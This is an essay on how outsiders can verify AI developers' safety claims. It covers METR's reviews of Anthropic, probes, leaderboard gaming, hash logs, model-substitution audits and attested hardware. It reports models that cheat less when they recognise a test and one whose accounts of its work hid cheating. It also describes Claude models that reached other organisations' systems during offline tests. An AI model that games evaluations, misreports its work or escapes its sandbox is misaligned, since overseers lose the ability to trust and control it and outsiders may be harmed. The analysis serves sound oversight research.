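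Anthropic's August risk report doesn't rely on behavioural tests alone to conclude that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, each of which supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the two arguments about training processes make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support the stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. But the good experience with earlier models presumably rests in part on tests similar to those in the alignment assessment. If models have been hiding something from such tests for several generations, the arguments from experience and from the alignment assessment would both fail.

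### How often do models recognise a test?

The second premise is partly empirical, because a model that behaves well only in tests has to recognise them. There is now a good deal of evidence that models often do. On the measure of evaluation awareness where Mythos 5.2 scored 43%, cheema reports that Opus 5 had scored 32% and Mythos 5.1 35%. Anthropic had already called the rates for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". The model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it, so a human who reads its written reasoning will miss some cases. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 verbalized this awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

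None of these figures estimates how often models hide something. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. Cheema complains that the company reports how common test awareness is but gives little or no estimate of whether it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to decide how far to discount the other test results.

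In a small outside experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one artificial task. But if other tasks give similar results, a developer that tests Fable 5.2 in ways it recognises as tests will underestimate how much it cheats.

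The same post gives a reason to be wary of an AI system's own account of its work. On a wider set of tasks, peralice first thought the automatic grader was wrongly flagging Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked innocent. After looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the descriptions.

The researchers' categories are not very precise. OpenAI quotes a model that reasons about earning a reward and wanting to "pass", and that calls its situation both an evaluation and a training environment. Such reasoning makes it hard to tell whether the model has recognised a safety test or tries to please a grader wherever it thinks there is one. Both are a problem for a verifier, because the model may stop behaving well when it believes nobody is grading it.

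A strategic model might limit itself to misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake, rather than aim for a spotless record. Models may also interfere with evidence about other models as well as about themselves. Anthropic has run simulations with models from six developers, looking for kinds of misconduct that included protecting another model and shaping an evaluation.

### Looking inside the model

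Two models that behave identically in tests may still differ internally. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want developers to supply evidence from the model's internals alongside behavioural results. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity to detect, for example, when the model is being deceptive.

In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An honest response was therefore at least about 20 times as likely to pass as a deceptive one, close to the invented ratio of 19 for a bank's direct reply. This is impressive because the text of a response may not show deception at all.

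But to train a probe, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive. They can set up situations in which a model conceals something, but they can't collect examples of an objective that nobody has discovered. A probe for deception also examines one response at a time, so it might find nothing if the model's hidden objective has no bearing on the conversation.

Interpretability tools let researchers study a model's internal workings, but the evidence on how much they help auditors is mixed. In Anthropic's 2025 work, they were key to winning the hidden-goal game. In AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours that Anthropic released later, the auditing agent did best with tools that work only from outside the model, though the internal tools sometimes helped. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended on how the researchers had planted it, so neither result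 is a reliable guide to misalignment that arises naturally.

Seth and Sankarapu agree that the methods are not mature enough to settle the question, and propose a trial. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. It would then have to show that a probe recognises the relevant requests, that disabling certain components makes the refusals much rarer, and that the mechanism first appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three tests within a fixed computing budget and publish the results even if the tests failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and some of the other tests are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

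They take seriously the objection that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. A developer could train a model so that the probe gives a clear signal that has little to do with how the model behaves in use. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder, but it would not help if the developer gave the verifier a different model from the one its customers use, since all three tests could then succeed on the wrong model. Even a verifier who can look inside a model therefore needs somebody, such as the cloud company that hosts it, to confirm which model it is.

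## What have outside evaluators been able to confirm?

An outside evaluator can read the evidence a developer has collected, rerun the developer's tests, or design its own tests. People tend to call all three "external evaluation", although each catches different faults.

An evaluator who only reads the developer's report can find weak arguments, missing information and figures that don't add up, but probably can't detect a carefully fabricated result. Rerunning the developer's test would expose the fabrication but repeat any fault in the test, such as one that lets the model recognise that it is being tested. An evaluator who designs a new test no longer depends on the developer's choice of questions, but usually still needs the developer to provide the model.

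By September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, so at least one finding had come from outside the company. But developers can refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined that month to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. But a company that unreasonably refuses its financial auditor may not get the audit opinion it needs, while an AI developer can usually release its model without any such opinion.

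METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has published unusually detailed accounts of what Anthropic let it see. Readers can tell from these accounts what METR checked itself and what it took on trust.

### A checklist, five questions and one interview

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on sabotage risk, the danger that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The draft covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, the team read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and internal evidence on how well the model could work autonomously.

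Besides this internal evidence, METR had some from outside Anthropic. It had previously measured the length of software tasks the Claude models could complete, and Anthropic allowed it to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny with a short explanation. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the test results might be misleading, and that it had withheld nothing essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. METR cannot publish the answers.

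In an audit, this would be a management representation. Like one, it is useful because it makes the company consider specific questions and makes a false answer harder to excuse later, but the company being checked still wrote the answers.

METR tried to test Anthropic's written claims by interviewing employees who had not seen them, an approach similar to sending a confirmation form with the balance left blank. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. But METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

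Suppose the company had given a false answer, and each employee with relevant knowledge had a 30% chance of knowing this and contradicting it. One interview would miss the falsehood 70% of the time. If nobody contradicts a true answer, hearing no contradiction in that interview favors the answer being true by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Five interviews would miss the falsehood about 17% of the time, and the ratio would be about 6, provided the employees don't all share the same mistaken belief. These figures are invented, but interviews could clearly give much stronger evidence than METR got on this occasion.

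METR's follow-up questions were more productive. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model can learn what its reasoning should look like, and the reasoning may then no longer show what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, but after investigating further it found evidence that this might be wrong and revised parts of the report.

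METR did not have the records it would have needed to find the mistake itself. It asked for details, and someone at Anthropic found the mistake while checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar case a year later. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

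Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. No outside team of ordinary size could read that many transcripts, so METR would have to sample them or rely on a similar search, perhaps one it ran itself.

These two corrections are good evidence that outside questions improve a developer's safety work, even when the outsider can't check the answers, but weaker evidence that METR would catch a developer trying to deceive it. A dishonest company could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, or left the missed transcripts out of the package. METR acknowledged in connection with the 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. It also could not check some answers at all. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the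 increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, which supported the argument that the new model was not dramatically more capable.

METR could give readers something close to real confirmation about Anthropic's redactions, because it had both the full report and the version Anthropic planned to publish. It confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred, and judged that the reasons given for the redactions were fair on balance. Only two of the missing passages mattered to its assessment, the computing estimates and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differ. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a partial description of both. Readers learn from this that Anthropic did not quietly drop the awkward parts, but not whether the full report is true.

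Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look only for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing.

METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant disagreements, including that Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out that evaluation awareness affected its alignment tests. METR's earlier draft had listed six, before Anthropic revised its report.

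### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's later reports. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw an unredacted sabotage report dated February 11 and then a revised one dated March 3, and published a separate review of each. This is good practice because readers can't tell from a review of the final version alone how much of the argument needed fixing.

In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model.

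METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could take over the work entirely.

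METR could see somewhat more than the public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave it a private supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research. METR could also use what it had learned in the March review, including five passages missing from the public sabotage report. All of this came from Anthropic, so METR was still examining the company's evidence.

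METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

A company can report the correct bank balance but support it with a useless document, and an auditor can then establish the balance by other means. METR's own tests served the same purpose. If METR had been able only to read, and not to test, it could have said that the argument was poor, but much less about whether the model was dangerous.

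METR did much less in its October 2026 review of another section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report, and METR calls it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After feedback from the company, METR changed some wording and a point of method, but none of its conclusions.

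In this section, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, so readers had a particular interest in an outside opinion. The reviewers assessed the company's reasoning, but they had no interviews, raw data or new tests to check whether the report's facts were correct.

The veto is a problem even though Anthropic did not use it, because readers can see published reviews but can't count any that a company suppressed, just as an auditor can't see bank statements that a finance director withholds. METR's critical review in May shows that unfavourable opinions about Anthropic could reach the public. That is reassuring, but it would be better if readers did not have to infer Anthropic's conduct from what was published.

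### An assessment with most of the evidence redacted

METR got much more access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews.

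Anthropic offered METR data on its training methods and the computing power it used for them, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and internal forecasts, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR called the access unprecedented. But Anthropic could still turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. So METR examined many records, but the scores in them came from tests Anthropic had run.

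Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can inspect the part of the argument that relies on an index combining scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures could reasonably believe the acceleration was modest. METR was more confident that it was large, partly because of other evidence it had seen.

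According to the opening statement of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't see it. METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

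Without that right, the public would have had only benchmark scores by which to judge METR's conclusion. Readers now know that there is more evidence and roughly what it concerns, but they have to trust that METR interpreted it correctly. METR admits that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. It wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa notes.

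Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and if faster progress is dangerous, it is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything interesting about its research. In 2025, METR examined the redactions to Anthropic's report and found them reasonable. This time, according to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

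A committee of the British House of Commons then tried to see the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

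Byrne has the stronger argument, at least on the reason White gave. Competitors would learn nothing from a copy that the committee kept secret. Each additional reader would make a leak somewhat more likely, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members or advisers read the text under supervision. A second reader whom Anthropic had not chosen would make METR's conclusions considerably more credible.

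### The public wording and the private estimate

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

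As far as anyone knows, the public sentence was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. The same problem arises when a bank correctly states an account's balance but doesn't mention that somebody else can withdraw the money.

In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

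According to Mowshowitz, the result surprised METR, whose staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. That METR changed its mind after seeing the records is some evidence that it was not too friendly to Anthropic, since it did not just use them to support an opinion it already held. Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, but it had no obvious reason to resist them, because its chief executive had been warning about the acceleration since September. A finding that Anthropic wanted to deny would have been a harder test of METR's independence.

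### Evaluators with desks and laptops

METR did most of this work before a new arrangement began. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

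On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR such access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

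The company no longer has a veto, which is an improvement over the terms of the lightweight October review, which METR had started earlier. A company that can only redact can't stop an evaluator from announcing that a model is dangerous, although it may be able to remove most of the explanation.

The bigger advantage is that the evaluators are no longer limited to evidence selected for them. They can look for a document nobody mentioned, question the engineer who wrote it, and check both the document and the engineer's answers against the records of the experiment. To mislead them, a company would have to keep false records in several systems and rely on many staff to stay silent, which is much harder than editing a report. In terms of the earlier table, this access lowers the chance of seeing the same reassuring evidence when the claim is false.

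An embedded evaluator still relies on the company's own records. An auditor who works inside the finance department can read the whole ledger and watch the clerks make entries, and should certainly know more than one who gets a summary, but still writes to the bank. In the same way, an embedded evaluator checking a claim about computing power would still have to contact the cloud provider. For a claim about a model's hidden goals, working inside the company gives access to better tests and to the training history, but not to a record of the goals.

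Embedded evaluators might also rely on the models they are assessing. During the autumn study, Anthropic gave METR free use of an AI model, presumably Claude, and METR used it mostly for data analysis. An error by Claude in that analysis could have affected both Anthropic's records and METR's reading of them. Nothing suggests that this happened, and METR could reduce the risk by repeating important calculations by hand or with ordinary software.

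Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Redaction makes tests harder to repeat. If METR can't describe a measurement, a second evaluator can't repeat it, and readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR is more credible on this subject because it gains less from a favourable answer, but readers still have to ask how independent it is.

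### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

On the first point, Gyges can quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under that standard.

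Anthropic's own criteria are mostly about money. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it took no payment for the autumn study, which makes it more independent in that respect than financial auditors, since the companies they audit pay them. This answers the objection about pay fairly well but leaves the one about friendship, and the PCAOB's list of sources of bias includes personal ties. The field is small, and almost anyone able to assess an advanced AI model knows people who build such models. METR could keep staff with close personal ties off particular assessments, as accounting firms do, and name the people who worked on each one.

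Dependence on access is harder to deal with than pay. METR's most interesting work requires data that only the developer can provide, and the developer can stop providing it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite, even if no one mentions it. But METR also has a reputation to protect, and it would be of little use to Anthropic as a reviewer if the public thought it always agreed. It published an unfavourable review in May and got more access afterwards.

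It also helps if the evaluator works with several companies. In early 2026 METR assessed the danger of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report says otherwise, none of the four withheld information that mattered to the conclusions. An evaluator with access to four companies is harmed less by losing access to one, and can notice when a company refuses something that the others allow.

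Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, METR, just as Wirecard's managers chose the trustee who confirmed their money. The comparison is unfair to METR, which publishes its methods and had worked with other developers before Anthropic invited it in. But the arrangement has the same weakness, and would be dangerous at a company that sought a more compliant evaluator. A regulator could remove most of the problem by choosing the evaluator or by limiting companies to an approved list.

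Gyges's points about staff and authority are well supported. Two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks do about as much as one person does in half a year, and this was for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts. Six embedded people can do much more, though still only a small part of what a bank's supervisors and auditors do. Bank supervisors also have the legal power to demand a document and punish a bank for refusing, while METR can only ask and then tell the public if it gets no answer.

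One can reply that METR doesn't need authority if publication alone changes what companies do. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had released between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could amount to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

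Casper and colleagues looked for company responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to have publicly documented it and linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86%). Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

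The 86% can include findings that companies acted on. A developer may fix a problem quietly, or fix it in the next model without crediting whoever found it. Some evaluators also send their results to the company before publication, so the company may have dealt with the problem before anyone else hears of it. Anthropic's revisions after METR's questions in 2025, for example, came before publication.

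Still, the study undermines the idea that publication holds companies accountable. Outsiders could identify an attributable response to only 25 significant findings in more than three years. For the rest, they can't tell whether the company fixed the problem without saying so or left it alone. A financial auditor who finds an error asks the company to correct it, checks the correction, and can refuse to give a clean opinion if it isn't made. Casper and colleagues recommend similar formal rules for AI, covering access, response, repair and follow-up, based on how governments oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

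### How much assurance, and who requires it?

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an audit can establish. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The auditor relies less on the company's word as the level rises. At the lower levels, an auditor can find weak practices and honest mistakes, as METR has done repeatedly, but a company that plans its deception well could still mislead the auditor.

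METR's reviews differ widely on this scale. The lightweight review of October 2026 relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote. In the November assessment, METR could compare many kinds of records with one another and with what staff told it, so a false account would have been much harder to sustain. But METR worked from records Anthropic agreed to supply, and the company could refuse requests. Neither review could rule out a serious, well-organised deception. There is no sign of one, and Anthropic has corrected its own errors in METR's presence more than once, but a high assurance level is meant to make such judgements about character unnecessary.

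Existing commitments are far less demanding. According to Anthropic's summary of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Partnering could mean hosting six evaluators in a company's offices or sending one evaluator a PDF, so the pledge's value depends on details such as what the evaluator may see and publish.

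California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which must include its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require it to give evaluators any particular access, but customers and officials can see which developers use outside evaluators and ask the others why they don't.

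The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that may pose systemic risks, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. It may also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations can run these tests, so the second exception could apply quite often.

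## What can hardware and cryptography confirm?

An evaluator working inside a developer can read many records, but someone may have altered some of them beforehand. The evaluator also can't easily show outsiders that the tested model is the one customers use. Several technical methods address these two problems by replacing some of the trust in people with trust in mathematics, statistics or a chip.

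### Which Llama 4 was on the leaderboard?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. It quickly reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better. Researchers who read Meta's documentation more closely found that the model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and had not released, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

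LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the released version to its ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that the earlier entry was a customised model. The released version did much worse, placing 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had a partial defence. Its launch announcement, which Willison also reproduced, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and a spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of variants. Meta also denied training its models on test questions. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models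 for different benchmarks. But LeCun also said he had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

Nobody has shown that any votes were fake, and the voters did not work for Meta. The score was decent evidence about a model that the public couldn't use. The same mix-up in a safety test would be more serious, because customers might get a model that nobody had tested.

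The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which auditors would call a management representation. Arena also treats the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Those votes are much better evidence because they don't depend on the company's word.

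### Hash commitments and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a record without showing it, by publishing its hash.

Suppose a model misbehaved in 3 of 1,000 trials. On March 1 the developer sends an evaluator the SHA-256 hash of the character 3, which begins with 4e074085. In June the developer reports that the model misbehaved twice. The evaluator computes the hash of 2, which begins with d4735e3a, and sees that the figure has changed.

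In this version, the evaluator could have found the secret figure in March by hashing 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The developer therefore adds a long random string to the 3 before hashing, and reveals both the figure and the string in June. The evaluator can't guess the string, and the developer can't find another string that would make a 2 match the old hash.

The match in June confirms only that the developer had this exact record by March 1, and only if someone other than the developer kept the hash and the date. The developer could still have written a false 2 in March, or sent separate commitments to 0, 1, 2 and 3 and later opened whichever was convenient.

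An append-only log makes the second trick visible. Each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who deletes or changes entry 40 must also rewrite every later entry. An outsider who has saved a recent hash will notice the change. The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, so readers need to compare their latest hashes.

Such a log would be most useful if developers had to enter each test, with the hash of the model, before running it. Readers could then see when a result was missing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and argued that companies could bias their scores by publishing only the best one.

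LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test variants privately. It estimated the resulting advantage at only about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would reduce it to zero. That is a good answer for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but a developer that runs a safety test once before release gets no new results, so a lucky one would stay in the report.

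Even a perfect log has no entry for a test that somebody ran on a machine outside the system.

### Comparing the tested model with the deployed one

If two model files have the same hash, they are the same model. But a customer who sends questions to a model over the internet receives only text, not the file, and a provider could save money by having a cheaper model write some of that text. A developer could also serve one model to evaluators and a different one to everyone else.

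In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious ways to detect when a provider serves a different model from the one it claims. Asking a model for its name is unreliable because the provider can instruct it to give another name. In earlier work, a classifier trained on samples of text told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used similar classifiers to tell models from compressed copies, which store the same weights less precisely, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

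Checking for identical answers doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely word, but the text from outside providers never exactly matched the text from the researchers' own machines, probably because of small differences in hardware and software. A provider may also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the right model.

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) does considerably better. The auditor sends a model 200 questions and uses its own copy of that model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still stand out and compares that count with what honest settings produce.

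For each of 26 ordinary honest services, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

For a verifier, the evidence a pass provides matters more than the evidence an alarm provides. In one setting that imitated ordinary use, the method caught 69% of cases in which an outside provider answered a tenth of the questions with the previous version of Qwen, a Chinese model. A pass was therefore about 3.2 times as likely from an honest provider as from this dishonest one. But when the previous version's answers came from its developer's own platform, the method caught none of the cases. A pass was then about as likely from a dishonest provider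 as from an honest one, so it was worthless as evidence against that substitution.

The method also needs the weights of the claimed model, which are public for Qwen but not for Claude. An embedded evaluator might run the calculation inside the company and send the questions from an ordinary customer account, so the company could not easily give the evaluator special treatment.

### Tests in attested hardware

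A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer where even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what runs. The chip can also issue an attestation, a statement of which software it loaded, signed with a key that should never leave the chip.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to let a developer and an auditor run a test without trusting each other. An enclave first starts with software that both can inspect. It creates an encryption key and attests to it. Once both have checked the attestation, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

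The result confirms that this exact model got this score on this exact test. The auditor never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. Optionally, customers can then use the model in an enclave that loads only the audited file, and each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit. This would address the Llama 4 problem much better than a written promise.

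The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the prices they list, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. They report a ratio of 21.7, which fits their run on ordinary processors without an enclave.

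Most of this cost comes from using ordinary processors, not from attestation. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected test. When Cai and colleagues served a model of similar size from an Nvidia GPU, switching on the GPU's protection reduced its output by only about 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64. These were small models, though. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protected computing did not yet work across more than one.

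Compression causes another problem. The prototype's compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The enclave can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. If customers use the original, the test was again run on a slightly different model.

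Everyone must also trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Amazon would be an awkward choice for a test of Claude because it has invested in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. However, a flaw in any one of these systems could leak the model or the questions.

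An attestation about software also doesn't necessarily show which machine the user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of connecting to enclaves. A user could check a genuine machine and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Peregrine's auditor had a similar problem with Wasendorf's post office box.

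### When the developer owns the machine

People with physical access to a server have broken this kind of protection more than once. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that they could forge the attestation reports of TDX, Intel's current system for protecting whole virtual machines. In October 2025, Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* had announced research on Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems in which researchers also used physical access.

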